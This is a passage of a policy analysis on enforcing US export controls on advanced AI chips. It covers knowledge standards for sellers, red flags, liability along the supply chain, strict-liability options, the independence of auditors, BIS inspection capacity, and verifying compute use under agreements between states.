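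BIS relied on the combined knowledge of employees in sales, finance, engineering and other departments to show that Cadence knew these facts. Nobody alleged that the company's only export-control officer knew them. The doctrine of collective knowledge allows an authority to infer from such combined knowledge that a company knew certain facts, but not that it intended to break the law.

In January 2019, Cadence had asked the buyer for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, but the letter did not protect Cadence from the penalty. A customer's certificate is therefore a poor defence for a seller whose own staff have reasons to disbelieve it.

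BIS also referred to circumstances that "should have prompted further due diligence", which sounds much like negligence. Because Cadence settled, no court tested that wording. A company whose employees suspected nothing would have a better defence than Cadence, some of whose employees used the buyer's acronym and the university's name together in correspondence.

### Red flags and self-blinding

Under BIS's guidance, a seller generally has no duty to "go behind" a customer's statements unless there is a red flag, meaning something suspicious about the sale. The seller must then ask about the end use, the end user or the destination, and judge whether the answers explain the suspicious fact. If they do, the seller may proceed. Otherwise it should abandon the sale or give BIS the facts, for instance in a licence application.

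BIS lists more than two dozen red flags, including a customer with little or no business background, a customer that declines routine installation, and a freight company named as the final destination. Uncertainty about who will end up owning or using advanced computing equipment is also a red flag.

A company blinds itself if it cuts off information that would normally reach it, for example by having its salespeople tell customers not to discuss where the goods are going. BIS does not accept this ignorance as a defence, and usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. BIS may also regard it as self-blinding if a company has no procedure for reporting suspicious facts to senior staff.

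This still gives sellers a reason to avoid optional questions. A seller that asks them may find a red flag, which it must then pay to investigate, and it may lose the order. A less careful competitor may never come across the red flag.

### A data centre that doesn't answer

The November 2026 rule partly removes this advantage for sales to foreign data centres. Under Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1), BIS expects a seller to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, even if nothing looks suspicious.

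Under the note, as National Law Review quotes it, a data centre's refusal or inability to provide enough information is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller can resolve it before proceeding. Law firms emphasise different parts of this rule. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says the seller must resolve the red flag before proceeding, while Katten emphasise that the seller "will be presumed to know of a prohibited end use" unless it does so.

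If a data centre doesn't answer, BIS can presume that the seller had knowledge, and the seller has to overcome that presumption. This makes silence much more serious than an ordinary red flag. When a seller ignores an ordinary flag, the risk is that BIS will later prove it had knowledge.

The quoted text doesn't specify how a seller can resolve the flag. A site's small size should sometimes be enough. If a site will hold 600 H100s in total and has no link to another site, it can't give anyone more than 9.5 million TPP, which is below the limit of 12 million. The names of its customers then don't matter for this rule. For a site with 6,000 chips, the seller needs either a licence or reliable information about the customers.

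The presumption also applies when a data centre is honestly "unable" to answer, perhaps because its contracts don't entitle it to ask whom its customers work for. It is less clear whether a seller that ships anyway has broken the rule if the data centre turns out to have no covered customers. The seller could argue that it could hardly have known of a customer that doesn't exist, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because it had to resolve the flag before shipping.

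### Liability from the chip designer to the cloud customer

The EAR's definition of a "person" includes foreign citizens, firms and governments, so being outside the United States doesn't exempt a company from the rules. The table shows each party's usual legal position when a certificate further down the chain is false.

| Party | What it can most easily find out | When it may be liable |
|---|---|---|
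| Chip designer | Who buys directly from it | It knows, when it sells, that the chips will go to a prohibited user or place without a licence |
| Server builder | The buyer's order, papers and delivery address | Same; for a foreign data centre, an unanswered question about customers can supply the knowledge |
| Distributor | The reseller's identity and orders | It sells despite knowing that the reseller means to divert the chips |
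| Reseller | The next buyer and the delivery address | It re-exports without a required licence, or gives its supplier a false end-user statement |
| Data-centre operator | Accounts, bills and use of the chips | It signs a false statement, or lets covered companies exceed the limit without a licence |
| Cloud customer | Whom it works for | It lies to the operator in a statement that supports a licence or other export document |

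Suppose a server builder sells 40 servers to a distributor in March. The distributor sells them to a foreign reseller in April, and the reseller sends them to Shenzhen in May without a licence. The reseller is liable. The builder and the distributor generally aren't liable if each sale was lawful at the time and neither company knew of the plan. They have no general duty to track the servers after selling them.

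The controls still apply to the chips after a resale, so current law moves much of the responsibility to the new holder, which may be a small foreign company with no assets that American authorities can reach.

If the builder learns in June what happened in May, its March sale remains lawful, but it can no longer repair or upgrade those servers without authorisation. The EAR's General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to deal further with an item once they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. The builder also has a strong reason to question the distributor's next order. Cadence stopped selling to Central South CAD Center but breached this prohibition by transferring the buyer's hardware, software and technology to a related company, Phytium.

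The prohibition also covers lenders. According to the law firm MassPoint, BIS recognises that banks generally know less than exporters about whether goods fall under the EAR, but a bank still can't accept a customer's assurances when it has reason to know they are false.

BIS has applied General Prohibition 10 very broadly to some chips. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that BIS presumes an earlier violation in the supply of Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, so anyone who uses, finances or repairs one without the necessary authorisation risks a violation. BIS was more lenient towards data centres in its 2026 guidance on chips for companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing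 Items* reports that, until further notice, the guidance does not require genuine operators to stop using or servicing their chips if their activities otherwise comply with the EAR.

### Should Nvidia have noticed?

The dispute over OBON, the Bangkok company in the Super Micro case, is about how much a chip designer must infer from a large order. According to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, Bloomberg named Alibaba among the final customers. Alibaba denies any business ties with OBON or Super Micro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

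US officials argue Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers needed. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg he had never got "a straight answer" about how Southeast Asia could use so many chips without serving customers in China.

Nvidia answers that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a red flag. It also argues, according to Engadget, that a start-up can use servers to raise money and obtain data-centre space. On this view, it can make sense for a company to buy servers before it has a building, because lenders will accept them as security. Nvidia says it expects its partners to comply strictly with the rules.

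The officials have the better argument about the red flag. BIS's list includes customers with little business background, and a start-up that orders $2.5 billion of servers without an obvious place to put them is at least abnormal. In May 2025, BIS also advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, though that advice came too late for OBON's earlier purchases. Nvidia's growth plan may explain the order, so the red flag isn't an accusation, but under the guidance someone should check that explanation by asking for the site, the power contract or the lender's name.

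But "should have noticed" describes negligence. To hold Nvidia liable for knowing of the diversion, BIS would first have to establish what information reached the company. Super Micro sold the servers, so OBON was a customer of Nvidia's customer, and Nvidia may not have known its capacity. If Nvidia's sales staff knew the size of the orders and its engineers knew that no suitable building existed, BIS could combine the two under the doctrine of collective knowledge. It would then have to show that Nvidia was aware of a high probability that the chips would go somewhere that required a licence. Awareness that the building was late would not be enough.

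A calculation with invented rates shows why the seller's next question matters. Suppose 5% of start-ups placing such orders are fronts for buyers in China, and 90% of those fronts lack enough data-centre space. Suppose 20% of the honest start-ups also lack enough space, because they order early. About 19% of the start-ups without enough space are then fronts. That is enough to justify a question but hardly a "high probability", although the EAR give no number for that term.

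The seller now asks for an address and a power contract that it can confirm with the electricity company. If 80% of the remaining fronts and 5% of the honest start-ups fail to provide them, about 79% of the customers that fail are fronts. A seller that ships anyway is in serious legal trouble. A seller that foresaw the answer and decided not to ask may be too, because BIS can infer knowledge from willful avoidance.

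No public evidence establishes that anyone at Nvidia made such a decision, and Engadget reports that nobody has accused the company of abetting smuggling. If Nvidia had asked, the defendants might have given it the same false leases they allegedly gave Super Micro's compliance staff. A seller probably would not have had knowledge if it had checked a convincing forgery and honestly believed it was real. On the public record, the officials have shown why Nvidia should have asked about OBON, but they have not shown that it broke the law.

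### Strict liability

Congress could make sellers strictly liable for diversion, so that a seller would pay a penalty whenever its chips reached a prohibited user, even if it had no reason to expect this. The law already comes close to this for an exporter that ships directly to a destination without the required licence. Strict liability for diversion would also make sellers answerable for what later buyers do.

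The case for doing so is that ignorance would no longer be a defense. BIS wouldn't have to search for incriminating emails, and sellers would have a financial reason to ask questions before each sale and to write the buyer's promises into the contract. Chip designers and large server builders are also better able to pay for checks than BIS, which has few inspectors abroad.

The cost would fall heavily on honest suppliers and their customers. Suppose a reseller earns $500,000 (5%) on a $10 million order, and the penalty for a diversion is $20 million, twice the order's value. If every diversion led to that penalty, the reseller would lose money on average by serving any customer with more than a 2.5% chance of diverting the servers. In the example above, the start-ups that provided a confirmed address and power contract would still have a 4.7% chance of being fronts, so the reseller would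 refuse them, although more than 95% of them are honest. If only one diversion in four led to a penalty, the limit would rise to 10% and the reseller could accept them.

Large sellers could spread this risk over many orders or buy insurance, but small resellers might leave the market. New companies in countries near China would find it hardest to buy chips. A seller that discovered a diversion would also have a reason to keep quiet, unless the law reduced penalties for sellers that reported diversions. The American companies would pay for frauds by foreign resellers whom the authorities can't reach.

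The trade is already sensitive to stricter rules. In early December 2026, Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told server suppliers and manufacturing partners to halt shipments while it adapted to the new US export rules. Those rules include licence requirements as well as the presumption of knowledge, so the halt is only indirect evidence of how strict liability would affect the trade.

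Some options fall between strict liability and the present definition of knowledge. In 2004, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to that definition, along with a safe harbour for exporters that took certain steps. This would have brought the law closer to negligence and given careful sellers some certainty, but BIS was still using the older definition in the Cadence settlement.

A similar bargain would suit large chip sales better than strict liability for every resale. A seller could be liable if it skipped specified checks, and protected if it made them honestly and resolved any problems it found. The checks would have to include evidence that the buyer can't easily forge. For example, if an order needs 100 megawatts, Nvidia or Super Micro could, with little effort, call the electricity company before the first server ships.

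## Who audits, and who pays the auditor

If the law protected sellers that made specified checks, it would matter a great deal who did the checking. Prosecutors allege that when Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to know more about their buyer in Southeast Asia, one of the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor. If that is true, better equipment would hardly have helped, because the people under suspicion had chosen who would inspect the servers.

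### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor is independent of a company if four conditions hold:

1. Neither has an ownership stake in the other, and they have no common owner.
2. The auditor's fee does not depend on the result.
3. The company did not choose the auditor.
4. Somebody else repeats part of the auditor's work, and the auditor doesn't know in advance which part.

The third condition is missing most often. Suppose an operator pays $20,000 for an annual audit, whatever the auditor finds. An auditor who reports missing chips keeps this year's fee but will probably lose next year's, and other operators may hear about it. The fee for each audit is fixed, but the auditor's income over several years still depends on the results. The fourth condition also guards against laziness, such as copying last year's inventory without visiting the building.

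Official schemes often require less than full independence. Australia's Department of Agriculture, in its *Approved auditor information*, bars auditors from being direct employees of the registered export businesses they audit. But the business generally pays the auditor, and the department does not count this as a conflict of interest.

An authority that wants to verify a certificate of control can choose among four arrangements:

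| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The operator checks itself | The operator | Cheap, and the operator knows the facts | A dishonest operator would have to report itself |
| Auditor hired by the operator | The operator | The operator | Brings in outside experts | A strict auditor may lose the client |
| Accredited auditor assigned by an authority | The authority, ideally by lot | All operators, through a common fund | The auditor has no client to please | The authority must run the scheme and recheck the work |
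| Government inspection | The government | Taxpayers | Legal powers and no client | Few inspectors, and limited access abroad |

Most certificates of control are still self-certified. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) also describes end-use certificates and letters of assurance as self-certification, and warns that someone has to corroborate them.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should pick and pay auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The study found this system "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

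The experiment changed the auditors' incentives at one group of plants. Auditors were assigned at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. Their pay came from a central fund, so a plant couldn't withhold it. Other people repeated some of the measurements, so an auditor who invented a figure risked being caught.

Auditors under these rules reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely passed as compliant fell sharply. The plants then cut their emissions. This last result is the most valuable to an authority, since it suggests that the plants had been polluting partly because they could count on a good report. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't establish which mattered most. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers took their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental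 Protection Agency.

### From chimneys to chips

An auditor hired by a data centre would have the same incentive that spoiled the Gujarat pollution audits. To keep the client, the auditor could report 11.9 million TPP for a customer above the limit of 12 million. BIS might look for suspicious numbers of reports just under the limit, but these would be weak evidence. An honest operator may deliberately stay under the limit by renting out only 757 H100s, so only a repeated measurement can distinguish a false report from an honest one.

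Some claims are easier to recheck than others. A second auditor can count chips and compare serial numbers a week later, and should get the same answer unless someone has moved them. If the second auditor finds replicas, though, the first can say that the real servers were still there during the first audit. A claim about who used the cluster in March is harder to recheck in June, because both auditors may have to rely on the same records from the operator. The trial therefore applies best to the location of chips and much less well to their use.

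The sums at stake also differ. Suppose an auditor's accreditation is worth $2 million in future profits, and the authority repeats one audit in 20 and withdraws the accreditation of anyone who filed a false report. If the repeat always exposes a false report, filing one costs the auditor $100,000 on average. That easily outweighs the income from a client who pays $20,000 a year, but not a bribe of $1 million, which a smuggler could afford if the servers are worth hundreds of millions. The authority would have to repeat more than half the audits to make that bribe unprofitable, so for large frauds it needs the threat of prison as well.

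Evidence from financial auditing is more encouraging about auditors paid by their clients. Companies listed on American stock exchanges hire their own auditors, but a public board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors' work. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* finds that, on the weight of the evidence, such inspections improve the quality of audits. Inspection can thus offset some of the harm of letting clients choose their auditors, but probably only if it is strong. The strength of any check on AI auditors would depend on how many people BIS can spare.

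### BIS's own inspectors

BIS officials have no client to please, but there are few of them. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress that the enforcement unit's budget for the 2026 fiscal year was $122 million. The unit had 299 positions, and BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad. He said enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad.

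BIS requested $450 million in total for fiscal 2027, compared with $235 million for 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. A bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, or 92% of the request. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports that BIS plans to add 290 enforcement agents in the United States.

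BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether it is genuine or whether the goods are where they should be. All but 54 took place after shipment. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, not only AI chips.

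The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that, over five fiscal years, BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit after shipment, or roughly one in 14,600.

This ratio makes BIS look worse than it is. In its reply to a separate audit about Russia and Belarus, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), BIS pointed out that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, hardly need a security check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, which conducted the audit, asked BIS to estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a target would push staff to hurry. Hurried checks are a real danger, but without that estimate nobody can tell whether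 1,840 checks are nearly enough or far too few.

BIS also defended the checks it had made by noting that almost 20% of those concerning Russia and Belarus had not ended favourably. Of 676 checks, officials rated 38 unfavourable and 94 "unverified", meaning they couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or they couldn't find the company. An unverified check is a good reason to stop selling to a buyer, but it doesn't establish where the goods went.

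Government inspectors need a second check too. Of the 642 visits planned for China and Hong Kong, 23 never took place, and BIS managers learned of this only from the Inspector General. Staff had left another 76 files open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year. In 13 of these cases, staff had not added a buyer with an unsatisfactory result to BIS's watch list, so the buyer could have kept ordering without extra scrutiny. The tracking software couldn't send reminders, and supervisors had to check the files one by one.

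### The proposal for export auditors

Because BIS has so few inspectors, Avellar and Grunewald favour checks that private companies can carry out under its supervision. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. Grunewald outlines one, developed with a colleague at IAPS, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an audit firm accredited by BIS, which would look for diversion, mainly through random visits. Accounting firms, product-testing companies and new specialists could apply for accreditation. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan and could penalise a firm that didn't carry it out.

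By the proposal's estimate, about 70 visits a month for every million AI chips would give auditors a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided they visit larger sites more often. At that rate, two million chips would require about 1,680 visits a year, almost as many as the end-use checks BIS made in 2025.

This estimate depends heavily on the number of sites. At seventy visits a month, auditors would make 420 visits in six months. If a million chips stood in 140 equally large sites, and auditors picked a site at random each time, any given site would have a 95% chance of at least one visit (1 − (139/140)⁴²⁰). With 1,400 sites of about 700 chips each, the chance would be only 26%, and auditors would need ten times as many visits to get back to 95%. This model also assumes that a visit always exposes a diversion. If each visit had only a 50%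 chance of doing so, the chance of detection with 140 sites would fall from 95% to about 78%.

Grunewald estimates that inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' price. That comes to just under $3,000 a visit, which seems low for sending someone abroad who can tell a working server from a replica. But even at ten times the estimate, inspections would cost $25 per chip per year, a small fraction of the roughly $50,000 chip price these figures imply.

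The bigger problem is that the importer hires the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat. BIS would accredit auditors and could impose penalties, which would make the scheme stricter than an ordinary private audit, but an auditor could still make every visit in the approved plan without looking very hard.

BIS could correct this by choosing an accredited firm at random for each site and paying it from a fund. At Grunewald's estimate, importers would contribute only $2.50 per chip per year. If importers choose their own auditors, those who have something to hide, or who just dislike interruptions, will prefer the auditor that finds least. The main argument for letting them choose is that competition would lead auditors to invent cheaper and better methods, but BIS could keep some of that competition by giving more work to firms whose findings hold up when someone repeats the visit.

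Importers might accept an assigned auditor if they got something in return. Grunewald suggests that BIS could waive the licence requirement for certain exports if an approved auditor monitors the goods. Since November 2026, most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore have needed a licence, so a waiver would be attractive there. But a waiver would also remove BIS's own review of the buyer before the sale, so a bad audit would do more harm. BIS could instead require an audit as a condition of each licence, which is slower for the importer but keeps both checks.

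Grunewald estimates that three people could set up the programme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. That seems optimistic if BIS also has to recheck the auditors' work. Private auditors would reduce the need for inspectors abroad but probably increase the need for investigators. Good auditors will report more missing chips, somebody has to investigate each report, and Kessler's agents already have more leads than they can follow.

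### Testing laboratories under the January 2026 rule

The rule on H200-class chips, published in the Federal Register, already requires a private outside laboratory to confirm, before each shipment to China or Macau, that the chips perform as the licence application states. The laboratory measures their processing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their connections to other chips. It may test only a sample of the chips, which it picks itself.

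| Condition of independence | What the rule requires of the laboratory |
|---|---|
| No ownership tie | No ownership or financial stake in any party to the transaction; headquarters in the United States; no control by a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| No fee that depends on the result | No benefit from the export apart from the testing fee; no express ban on a fee that depends on passing |
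| No choice by the audited company | None: the exporter picks the laboratory and gives BIS its name |
| A second check | BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, but the rule schedules no repeat tests |

BIS's introduction to the rule describes the laboratories as free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers, but the operative text bars a stake only in the parties to the transaction. A laboratory partly owned by the factory that made the chips might therefore qualify if the factory isn't a party.

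If BIS disqualifies a laboratory, every exporter that uses it loses access to the milder licence review until that exporter names another. This gives exporters a reason to avoid laboratories with doubtful reputations, and it may also make BIS hesitate to disqualify a laboratory that several large exporters depend on.

Letting the exporter choose the laboratory does less harm in chip testing than it would in an audit of control. Chips of the same model should perform alike, so BIS or a competitor can buy any unit on the market, test it again and find out whether the laboratory passed a chip above the limit.

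But even a perfect laboratory report doesn't show who controls the chips. BIS put its independent check where access is easy, in the United States before export. An auditor of control would have to work at the buyer's site in China for as long as the chips remained there. The rule's independence conditions would suit such an auditor reasonably well if BIS also required auditors to be chosen by lot and to make repeat visits.

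### Capture, secrecy and access

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the location of chips, at least on large sites. Three other objections are more serious.

Auditors and regulators may come to share the industry's point of view, which economists call capture. The large accounting firms also sell tax advice and consulting, and a firm that hopes to win a chip company's consulting business has a reason to be lenient even if BIS assigned the audit. An authority can rotate auditors and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit, but it can't do much about officials who hope for a well-paid job in the industry. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* mentions this danger for public regulators in general. Publishing how often repeat visits contradict each auditor's findings would help, because outsiders could then see whether the authority acts on bad results.

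Operators object that auditors would learn their secrets. A visitor to a data centre sees how the servers are connected and how much room is left for expansion, and an audit firm may also work for a competitor. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection "invasive". For a location audit, the auditor needs serial numbers and a look inside some servers, but no programs, data or customer names, so a confidentiality agreement with heavy penalties is probably enough. To audit who uses the cluster, the auditor also needs customer records, which is a good reason to reserve this kind of audit for large clusters.

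Access abroad is the hardest of the three. BIS arranges its visits with embassies and foreign governments, and notifies governments or companies beforehand, which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. A private auditor can avoid some of this if the operator agreed by contract to unannounced visits when it bought the chips. The auditor then needs no diplomatic appointment, and an operator that refuses entry can lose its next shipment. Grunewald counts only one BIS export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, so a private firm with local offices would reach far more sites.

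A contract can't override local law, however. If a foreign government forbids the operator to hand over records, or arrests an auditor for collecting them, even a willing operator may be unable to comply. BIS can still treat the missing audit as a failed one and refuse more chips. That is harsh on an honest operator, but otherwise any government could protect dishonest ones by banning audits.

### When the government helps to hide the sharing

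In an agreement between rival states, the government hosting the data centre may itself have ordered the deception, whereas the cases so far have assumed it is at worst uncooperative. Suppose state X has promised state Y that no military developer will use the clusters on an agreed list. Developer A runs one of these clusters and certifies that it complies, but X's defence ministry has told A to give a military laboratory 30% of the cluster's hours.

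Assigning auditors by lot doesn't help Y if X licenses every firm on the list. The outside records that expose a dishonest company also become much less useful. An electricity company or a bank normally has no reason to lie for A, but X can order both of them, and its own customs office, to produce matching figures. An employee who reports the sharing may face a treason charge instead of dismissal. Fines don't deter A either, because X won't collect them.

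Y could send its own inspectors, but X would suspect them of spying, perhaps correctly. X could also accuse Y of inventing any violation they reported. Both sides can trust an inspection only if it protects X from false accusations and Y from concealment.

Part of the answer is to give neither state sole control of any step. Inspection teams can include members from both states and a third country. The states can pick the site by combining secret numbers, as the parties do for the secure gateway, so that neither can steer the choice. The inspectors can bring several identical instruments. X picks one for use, and afterwards X's experts and Y's each take another apart to look for hidden functions. Cankaya's sealed facility applies the same principle to checking the work itself, with separate clusters for each side and a third party. The members of the agreement can fund the inspectorate on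 a fixed scale, so that a state under suspicion can't cut the inspectorate's budget.

Joint inspection works best at declared sites, and a government has more ways than a company to keep a site undeclared. After it failed to discover Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA moved to what Avellar and Grunewald call a state-level approach. It now draws on a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities and adapts its inspections to the country as a whole, instead of only checking facilities one by one. For AI, this would mean checking whether a country's chip imports, chip factories, power stations and research staff, taken together, fit the list of clusters it has declared.

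A state can also refuse to let auditors in, for instance by declaring that a data centre has become a military base. BIS can respond to a refusal by withholding chips, but only because the buyer still wants American ones. If X makes its own chips, Y's main threat is to leave the agreement, which it may be reluctant to do over access to one building. X and Y would therefore do better to agree in advance how many days a refusal may last and which of Y's own obligations lapse after that.
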